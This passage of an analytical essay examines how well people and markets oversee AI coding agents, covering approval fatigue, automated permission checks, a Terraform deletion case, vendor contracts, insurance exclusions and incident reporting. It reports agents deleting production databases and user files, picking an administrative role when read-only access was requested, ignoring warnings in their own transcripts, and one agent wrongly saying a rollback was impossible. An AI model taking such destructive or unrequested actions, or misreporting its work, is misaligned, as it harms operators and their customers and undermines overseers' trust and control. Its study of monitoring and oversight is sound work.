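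### Fuller logs, and what is missing from them

Agents may be much easier to investigate than people. An engineer who deletes a database may leave a list of typed commands and an unreliable memory of what happened. An agent's harness can store every message, command and error, and an investigator can rerun the agent without it remembering the first attempt. The TraceElephant results support this view, since a fuller record nearly doubled the accuracy of finding the faulty step.

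The record may also contain warnings that nobody acted on. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the transcript contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the failure. The agents acted on it in only seven. An investigator who finds such a warning can ask whether a harness that checked for it would have prevented the damage.

But even a complete transcript of the agent leaves out part of the failure. It can show that a deletion succeeded, but not which permissions the operator meant to grant. It may also not show what the database held at that moment, or that a backup had stopped running a month earlier. He and Yu suggest that each proposed change carry a signed record of what the agent observed, which tools it used and why. That would help document the agent's part in the failure, although its stated reasons would be no more reliable than a confession.

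A rerun can also go wrong if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test system in 24 situations and restored it from exact copies. The system used random numbers to decide when a simulated tool failed, but the saved state didn't include its position in the random number sequence. With a 5% failure rate, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 situations, and with a 20% rate they did so in 20. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position as well, all 24 matched.

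The restored copies always agreed with one another, so someone who compared only the copies would have trusted them. The test used no language model and the final result never changed, so nobody knows how often such gaps would mislead someone investigating a real failure. Exact replay may also be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, so the investigator would have to compare many runs instead of repeating one.

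Logs are least informative about the people involved. If the engineer at AWS approved Kiro's deletion, a log could record the text of the permission prompt, the click, and the time between them, but not whether the engineer understood that the environment was live.

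## Whether the people overseeing agents can judge their work

An engineer who approves a deletion proposed by an agent may not understand it. This matters to the market argument, which assumes that buyers can tell good work from work that only looks finished. They need to be able to do so while they can still refuse a command, and when they decide whether to keep the agent.

Overseers can misjudge an agent's work because they lack knowledge, attention or practice. One who doesn't know the system may approve deleting a folder named "active" without realizing that it holds the only backups. Another may know this but approve the deletion without reading the prompt, because it is the sixtieth of the afternoon. A third may have once restored databases by hand but forgotten which step tends to go wrong. A training course can supply the missing knowledge, but it won't prevent inattention caused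 by too many prompts.

### Goods that buyers can't judge after using them

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a coat before buying it, but a wine only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new gearbox or just a new fuse.

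*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) counts software provision among the prime examples of such goods. It describes sellers who do more work than the buyer needs (overtreatment), too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), or less than they charge for (overcharging). An agent can produce similar results without intending to cheat. If asked to speed up a slow checkout page, it may rent servers that the shop doesn't need, or fix the page but leave the nightly backup switched off.

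People can judge much of an agent's work by using the system it maintains. A shop owner will find out that the orders table was deleted when they try to take an order. But they could use the system for years without finding out whether its backups can be restored.

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade in a laboratory to test how markets work when buyers can't tell what they need. Each buyer had a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller learned which it was, provided a minor or a major treatment, and charged for either one. If the major treatment costs the seller 6 and sells for 8, while the minor one costs 2, treating a major problem honestly earns the seller 8 − 6 = 2. Providing the minor treatment but charging for the major one earns 8 − 2 = 6 and leaves the buyer with the problem.

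Liability made the most difference. The market became much more efficient when sellers had to provide a treatment that worked. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had met before had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little treatment. Earlier experiments reviewed by Dulleck and colleagues had found that reputation and competition both helped when buyers could judge goods by using them. Vendors may therefore face much more market pressure over deleted tables than over untested backups.

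Buyers in the laboratory had less information than real customers, who read the news and talk to each other, because they knew only how a seller had treated them. But the experiment also made things easier for buyers, since they found out when a treatment had failed and the rules prevented sellers from undertreating them. A real firm would have to notice the missing backup and then show that the vendor was at fault.

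### Watching a machine do the job

Industrial engineers encountered the difficulty of overseeing automated systems decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people who used to run a chemical plant or fly an aircraft and now watch a computer do it.

People who only monitor an automated system lose track of its current state. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but somebody who steps in only when an alarm sounds has to act on very little information. According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

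Skills also fade with disuse, so a once-experienced operator may be out of practice by the time something breaks, and emergencies usually demand more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never learn it.

Even a perfectly alert expert can't check automated decisions as they happen, because companies automate decisions that a computer makes faster or better than a person. The expert can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task."

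People overseeing software agents have some advantages over reactor operators. A harness can hold a deletion for an hour while someone reads about it, and they can see the proposed command in writing. An overseer who gets a permission request every minute also isn't watching an empty display, as people did in the vigilance studies, so any loss of attention comes more from repetition than from boredom.

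There is less evidence on practice than on knowledge and attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Some developers seem to guard against this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 coding agent users, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

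### Expertise and the success of a session

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions measured how much users' knowledge of a task helps. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language was rated a beginner. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as in trouble if it showed clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

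| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad type of occupation. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task is enough to get most of it.

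Professional background made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. An optimist can reasonably conclude that buyers don't need to be engineers to get good work from an agent, and that knowing their own business helps a lot.

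However, the link between expertise and success comes partly from how they are measured. Claude bases its rating of a user's expertise partly on what the user asks it to verify, so a user who demands tests looks more expert and also produces the passing tests that count as evidence of success.

Neither rating shows whether the agent left the system safe. Suppose an agent fixes a checkout error by giving the shop's web server permission to change every table in the database. The tests pass, the owner says thanks, and the session counts as a verified success. The extra permission does no harm until a bug or an intruder uses it eight months later. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe what happens after a session.

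Serious failures are also too rare to affect these percentages much. If one group of users had a disaster in 1 of every 2,000 sessions and another in 1 of every 200, the disasters would make their success rates differ by less than half a percentage point, even if every one counted as a failed session.

The users in the study also made few of the kind of decisions that destroy data. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Experts can judge more of an agent's work, but those in the study also had more to judge because they delegated more at a time. Each of their prompts typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

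### One dangerous prompt among many

Permission prompts let the operator judge commands one by one. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check that reads each proposed action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

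In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing harmful.

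The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

People were also a poor backup for the check. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked six of them. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the check's, they should have blocked about 16. Apparently some of the commands that the check missed also looked harmless to people.

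The test setting probably exaggerates human carelessness. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, and a paid tester may mainly want to finish. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The drop after 50 prompts may partly reflect the kind of tester who clicks through that many.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and prefers users to let it run longer. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so wide that only a large bias could explain it, and I would be surprised if better conditions reversed it.

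People were far more alert in a smaller experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven.

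Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Claude Code's prompts show users strings of code, sometimes hundreds of times in a session, and nearly all are harmless. The difference suggests that the design and number of prompts matter a great deal. However, the actions aren't equivalent. Many people approved the unrequested $12 travel insurance, which was hardly negligent.

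In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may still be reading them, because if one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Claude's plans, which explain in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, provide clearer evidence. Users reject 39% of them, so people evidently do read them.

Someone who reads a command may still learn little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains.

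Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

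This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The share of flagged sessions that are harmful would be 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing damage but can't establish that it does.

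### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

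Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That is plausible and may be a better use of limited attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage wasn't among the common reasons listed. To prevent damage, users also have to interrupt in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

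Claude often stops to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This takes some of the burden off the overseer, but only if the agent is unsure when it should be, since an agent that is confidently wrong about which database is live has no reason to ask.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

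Developers who knew about incidents weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey is self-reported and its sample isn't representative, but it is evidence against the idea that a widely reported disaster makes other operators more careful.

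Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without checking them closely.

Vendors can also misread approval clicks. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If so, a vendor that treats each approval as evidence of good work will count many approvals from people who didn't check the work.

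### Alexey Grigorev and the course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud resources from a written description. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has built, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

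In February 2026 Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it. He describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to build everything again. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it began building before he worked out what was wrong. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

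Meanwhile he copied an archive with the old state file from his other computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with the list of everything behind the live course platform. He didn't notice. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying it would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. That sounded logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

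The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automated backups. AWS had kept a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours later. The AI Incident Database mentions the restoration, but OECD's AI-generated *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) presents the data as lost.

Fortune attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the trouble, but Grigorev, an expert, then watched several further steps and didn't stop them. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the destroy command. This can't be tested, but it is plausible, because he would have known what was in the folder. While overseeing the agent, he lacked the knowledge of the system's current state that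 Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to get.

He also didn't know that deleting a managed database on AWS deletes its automated backups. He was so used to Terraform that he felt he could make changes if somebody woke him at night, and that confidence seems to have made him more willing to delegate. He said afterwards that he was probably still overconfident.

His skill did not help with a command that looked correct, but it did help him see at once that a hundred new resources made no sense, and rebuild much of the infrastructure while AWS looked for the data. This fits Anthropic's finding that experts recover from trouble more often than novices.

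A permission prompt might not have saved him either, since `terraform destroy` looks the same whichever state file is in the folder. A list of what the command was about to delete would have shown the course database. Lemkin, who had far less technical knowledge than this expert, also accepted a plausible statement without checking it when his agent said a rollback was impossible.

### Auditors, certificates and automated review

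A driver who can't judge a mechanic's work can pay someone who can. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the institutions that improve markets where customers have this problem. For agents that operate production systems, the obvious candidates are auditors, certification and automated review.

Auditors are most useful for qualities that are hidden from the customer but easy for a specialist to test. After his loss, Grigorev set up a nightly program that restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query on it. An auditor could ask any firm for a month of such results without judging a single command. The test would expose a backup that can't be restored, but it wouldn't reveal wrong prices in a table the query doesn't read. Auditing the agent's conduct is harder, because most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed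 keep no log of it.

Certifying an agent as safe could take tens of thousands of tasks completed without an error, and the vendor may replace the model soon afterwards. A certificate for the environment the agent runs in would last longer. An inspector can confirm that the agent has no password for the production database, and this stays true when the model changes. Certifying operators would help less, since Grigorev presumably knew Terraform well enough to pass an exam on it.

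The auditor's work is also a credence good, so the buyer has to trust the auditor. An auditor paid by the vendor has some reason to be lenient. Making auditors liable for careless certificates would help, as liability did with the sellers in the laboratory.

Automated review has the advantage of covering every command without fatigue. Anthropic reports that its check stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs that used hundreds of processors. In another case, somebody had asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The company picked these examples itself, but they are the kind of mistake that damages production systems.

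A reviewer needs to know the state of the system as well as the command. When a command could discard unsaved work in a folder, Anthropic's check now receives information about whether the folder contains any before it evaluates the command. A check could have caught Grigorev's mistake only by reading the contents of the state file.

Yan built a model-based classifier that uses only tools' descriptions to sort them by their consequences, such as deleting or spending. When a user banned a category, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The classifier had made the remaining misses with high confidence.

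Handing the decision back to a person can also undo the benefit of an automated check. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and correctly referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts after its check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The session may well be long by then, and in long sessions the testers blocked only about 5%.

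Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is in tension with the 13.6% figure, but it can make sense if reviews are rare and the reviewer sees a plain account of what the change will delete. The figures for plans and for Yan's prompts suggest that people review more carefully under those conditions.

Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm has stopped working. A firm can test whether its engineers and its automated check still catch dangerous commands by occasionally planting a harmless command that looks dangerous, as the August experiment did, and counting how often they block it.

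## Who bears the loss and who learns of the failure

If an engineer approves the wrong command and a shop loses its orders, the shop pays first. It may recover some of the money from the vendor, the model developer, the infrastructure provider or an insurer. The market argument holds only if a good share of the loss reaches a company that can fix the fault. The contracts the parties accepted beforehand mostly determine how large that share is.

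### What the contracts promise

Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, applies its *Terms of Service* to people who sign up online and its *Master Services Agreement* to companies with a business contract. Replit (2026) revised its Commercial Agreement for business customers in February. Companies that build on Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and users of the software agent Devin accept Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026).

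| Contract | Most the company will normally pay | Losses it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, online sign-up | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Lost profits and other indirect losses |
| Anysphere, business | 12 months' fees | Lost data, revenue and profits |
| Replit, business | 12 months' fees | Lost profits, loss of use, business interruption |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Lost data, revenue and profits |
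| Cognition | 12 months' fees, or twice that for a breach of confidentiality or security | Lost data, revenue and profits |

All five contracts supply the product "as is," the usual legal phrase for selling something without promising that it works. Anysphere's business contract and Replit's also promise that the product will perform largely as its documentation describes. Replit's documentation states that the agent can't change the production database Replit manages, so a customer whose agent did change it would have an unusually good claim.

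The liability caps in Anysphere's business contract and in Cognition's don't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, but the customer would have to prove one of these. If customers turn on the feature that runs the agent's code without asking first, both Anysphere contracts make them "solely responsible" for the consequences, including outages and lost data. In June 2025, Anysphere added a more general warning that users bear all the risks of the model's suggestions (Schneider, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, 2025).

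### An outage compared with the cap

Suppose a shop pays $40 a month for Cursor, and Cursor's agent deletes the shop's orders database. The shop closes for two days and loses $6,000 in profit. It pays engineers $8,000 to rebuild the database and refunds $4,000 to customers whose orders were lost. Its total loss is $18,000.

Under the online terms, the cap is six months' fees, or $240, which is 1.3% of the loss. The business contract would raise it to $480. The shop could recover less than either cap, since lost profit doesn't count towards the claim, and it would probably get nothing if it had let the agent run code without review.

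The caps depend on what customers pay for the agent, which has little to do with how much damage it can do. In the earlier example, a vendor has 1,000 customers and its agent fails seriously once in 2,000 tasks, or about 250 times a year. If the customers are shops like this one, the failures cost $4.5 million a year and hit about 220 of the shops at least once. If all 220 won the maximum of $240 and then canceled, the vendor would pay about $53,000 and lose about $106,000 in annual fees, a total equal to 3.5% of the damage.

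A safeguard that prevented all these failures for $1 million a year would therefore save the shops much more than it cost, but the vendor would lose money by paying for it. The vendor could recover the cost by charging each shop $1,000 more, since the average shop would save $4,500. But the shops would pay that only if they believed the safeguard worked, and few could check. Bad publicity could make the safeguard worth paying for by driving away shops that hadn't had a failure themselves.

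Jason Lemkin had spent a little over $600 with Replit when its agent deleted his data, and Replit offered him a refund. If the 2026 business terms had applied, that refund would have been close to the most he could have won.

### Customers, model developers and hosts

An operator's customers are further removed from the vendor than the operator is. The car rental firms that PocketOS served had contracts with it, not with Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway, so when their bookings disappeared, PocketOS was the obvious company to ask for compensation.

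If a rental firm had sued, PocketOS would have had little contractual help. In their business contracts, Anysphere, Replit, Anthropic and Cognition all promise to defend customers against third-party claims that the product infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that an agent deleted a third party's data. Replit even requires business customers to defend Replit against claims that their use of the platform harmed a third party.

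Little of the loss reaches the model developer. Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of both itself and its model suppliers. It could in principle seek money from Anthropic, and a liability cap equal to a year of a large vendor's fees would be high. But Anysphere owes its own customers so little after a deletion that it has hardly any loss to pass on. Large vendors also presumably negotiate their own contracts, which are not public.

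Infrastructure providers protect themselves too. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups and warns them not to keep their data only on Railway. By default, Railway also makes no contractual commitment to database reliability, and it advises customers to practice restoring their backups.

The law can override some contract terms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for destroyed data. But it protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a shop that lost its order records would still depend on its contract.

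Nobody appears to have sued over the deletions at SaaStr, PocketOS or DataTalks.Club. Carrier Management (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, says most AI litigation has been about intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities.

Operators may be dissatisfied despite the lack of lawsuits. All three recovered their data, which greatly reduced what they could claim, and no lawyer would take a case worth $240. The 220 shops could share a lawyer in a class action, but Anysphere's and Anthropic's business contracts both rule that out. Anthropic and Cognition also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a few customers may have won money without the public hearing of it.

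### How insurers have responded

Insurance could restore some of the pressure that contracts remove. An insurer with thousands of clients sees far more failures than any one shop, and it can charge more to cover a dangerous agent. In the example, each shop's expected loss is $4,500 a year, over nine times what it pays for the agent. For an agent that failed only once in 200,000 tasks, the expected loss would be $45. Premiums near these figures would give buyers a much better idea of which agent was safer.

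Insurers would first have to agree to cover the risk, and many have moved toward excluding it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management, they apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims by other people for injury or damaged property. The wording quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI broadly enough to include a model that writes code.

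It is unclear how widely insurers use these exclusions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* mentions industry estimates that they appear in a large majority of new commercial forms. But according to the July article in Carrier Management, Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

They probably matter less for deleted databases than the headlines suggest, because general liability policies usually don't count electronic data as property. A shop would more likely claim on its cyber insurance. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks cyber or property policies may cover business interruption that involves AI. An agent vendor would rely on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims that a product or professional service failed.

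Some of that cover is also shrinking. The insurer Berkley wrote what the industry calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for its errors-and-omissions policies and two other types. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which can leave a loss that no single policy fully covers. Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputed claims.

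Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), says most companies haven't bought AI policies and many have lost cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company plans to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it benefits from that message.

According to InsuranceNewsNet, insurers adopted the exclusions because they can't price a risk with almost no history of losses. This is the same shortage of observed failures, made worse because insurers see only claims, not the tasks that went well.

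Some newer companies try to get around the shortage by testing or monitoring the agents directly. AIUC, a startup that Fortune (2025) profiled, combines a safety standard, audits that try to make an agent fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Harbor, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a standalone policy for small and medium-sized US businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

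The conditions for payment matter as much as the price. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes a product from the startup Armilla that would pay if a chatbot's performance fell well below expectations. An agent expected to delete a database once in 2,000 tasks could do so at that rate without falling below expectations, so the shop could lose its orders and receive no payment. Armilla (2026) has since raised its limit to $25 million per organization and advertises broader cover that includes autonomous agents.

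Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies launching insurance products, so it shows what they hope to sell more reliably than how they will handle claims. If the market grows, insurers will probably first ask for tested backups and narrow permissions, which can reduce claims within months. They have much less influence over how a developer trains its next model.

### Whether customers left

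Replit's customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. In June 2025, the month before the deletion, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said annualized revenue had passed $100 million. In September the company reported annualized revenue of $150 million and more than 40 million users, and raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Replit was close to another funding deal, at a valuation of about $9 billion. Lemkin also stayed, and SaaStr built more of its own apps on Replit.

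These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show that the deletion cost Replit nothing. Suppose annualized revenue would have reached $160 million by September without the deletion. Replit would then have lost $10 million in annualized revenue, and its revenue would still have risen by half. The market for coding agents was growing very fast, and many of the new customers had probably never heard of Lemkin.

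A better test would compare Replit's cancellations before and after July 18, especially among customers who kept real data there, with cancellations at rival vendors over the same weeks. Replit hasn't published those numbers. Even if cancellations hadn't changed, an optimist could argue that the threat of customers leaving pushed Replit to promise fixes within two days, and that this promise persuaded most of them to stay.

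Dissatisfied customers also stay because switching is difficult. Lemkin stayed at first partly because he already knew how the product worked. Replit hosts its customers' apps and databases, so leaving means moving a live system, which is risky. Its business subscriptions renew automatically unless the customer gives 30 days' notice, and payments are non-refundable. Customers have 30 days after the contract ends to move their data. Cursor is easier to leave because the code it edits is usually stored on the customer's own computers or with another company.

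When a customer does switch, the loss may fall on the wrong company. Cursor has offered models from several developers, so a customer who blamed Claude for a deletion could choose another model and keep paying Cursor's maker, Anysphere. A customer who blamed Cursor could move to another agent that also runs on Claude, and Anthropic might earn as much as before. Anthropic might also gain from a deletion by its own model. The agent that deleted Lemkin's records ran on Claude, and if he had left Replit for Claude Code, he would have started paying Anthropic directly.

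Vendors and model developers are also merging, which may direct the pressure better. Anysphere now names SpaceXAI as an affiliate, a term it uses for companies under common control. A page on its website is titled "Cursor is now Grok Build," after the Grok models from Elon Musk's AI company. When the same group sells the agent and trains the model, a cancellation costs it money whichever component was at fault. But the customer may also have fewer models to choose from, and so lose an easy way to complain.

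### Who hears about a failure

An agent's failure can easily stay known to only a few people. The operator may know what happened, while its customers know only that the service was down. The vendor hears about the failure if the operator complains, and the model developer may rely on the vendor to pass the complaint on.

Contracts can discourage customers from speaking publicly. Cognition forbids its customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information" about its services. It's unclear whether an account of one deleted database would break this rule, so a cautious legal department might not allow it. Anysphere lets business customers share benchmark results if they include everything needed to repeat the test, which is a much more reasonable condition.

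Privacy terms also restrict how vendors and developers can use what they receive. Anysphere promises not to train models on its customers' data without permission, and Anthropic makes a similar promise to commercial customers. A firm that has just lost its orders may welcome these promises, but they also mean that the full record of the failure may be unavailable for training unless the firm agrees.

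Public databases collect the failures that are publicized. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer wrote, in a post that got 4.5 million views, that OpenAI's newly released model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* draws on four published reports about such deletions and notes that OpenAI later confirmed reports of unauthorized file deletion. A user with few followers could have lost just as many files without anyone beyond OpenAI's support desk hearing about it.

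Postmortems, the reports that engineers write after a failure, can contain far more detail than press coverage. Alexey Grigorev and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published long accounts of their losses, but as operators they had incomplete information. Replit doesn't appear to have published the postmortem it promised, and Amazon keeps its review of the Cost Explorer interruption internal. Operators who publish may also differ from those who don't, since they have an audience and a business that survived.

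### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The main rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty covers the same systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

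Even then it will miss most deletions of the kind that hit PocketOS. An agent that maintains a web shop ordinarily isn't high-risk, although one that serves as a safety component in an electricity network can be. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the law, an incident is serious only if it leads to an outcome such as death, major damage to property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large developers to report safety incidents, but only those that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk.

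The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, may cover more failures. Its definition of a breach includes the accidental destruction of personal data, even if nobody stole anything. A firm that loses customer records must notify its privacy regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the firm doesn't have to tell the agent's vendor, and regulators don't normally publish these notices. A regulator could therefore receive 50 reports about one agent without anyone at the vendor seeing a pattern.

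### Why public counts can't give failure rates

The number of failures that reach a public database depends on three things:

public reports = tasks × failure rate × share of failures made public

Suppose a popular agent completes 100 million tasks a year and fails once in 100,000. It has 1,000 failures, and if 2% become public, a database lists 20. A less popular rival completes 10 million tasks and fails once in 20,000. It has 500 failures, and if 1% become public, the database lists five. A reader who compared the two counts would think the popular agent is four times as dangerous, although it fails one-fifth as often per task.

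Trends in public reports are misleading in the same way. If use of an agent triples while its failure rate falls by a third, the number of reports doubles. The number might also double or halve because journalists' interest in deleted databases has changed.

Selective reporting also affects which kinds of failure become known. A deletion that takes nine seconds and ends with a written "confession" makes a better story than the slow corruption of old invoices, which the firm may never notice. Incident totals also depend on how events are grouped. The AI Incident Database lists similar events as "variants" under the first reported case, so one entry can represent several losses.

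Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for securing data and monitoring AI, so it has a commercial reason to publish an alarming number. The cases may still be genuine, and an investigator could use them as leads to check one at a time, but could not calculate a failure rate from them.

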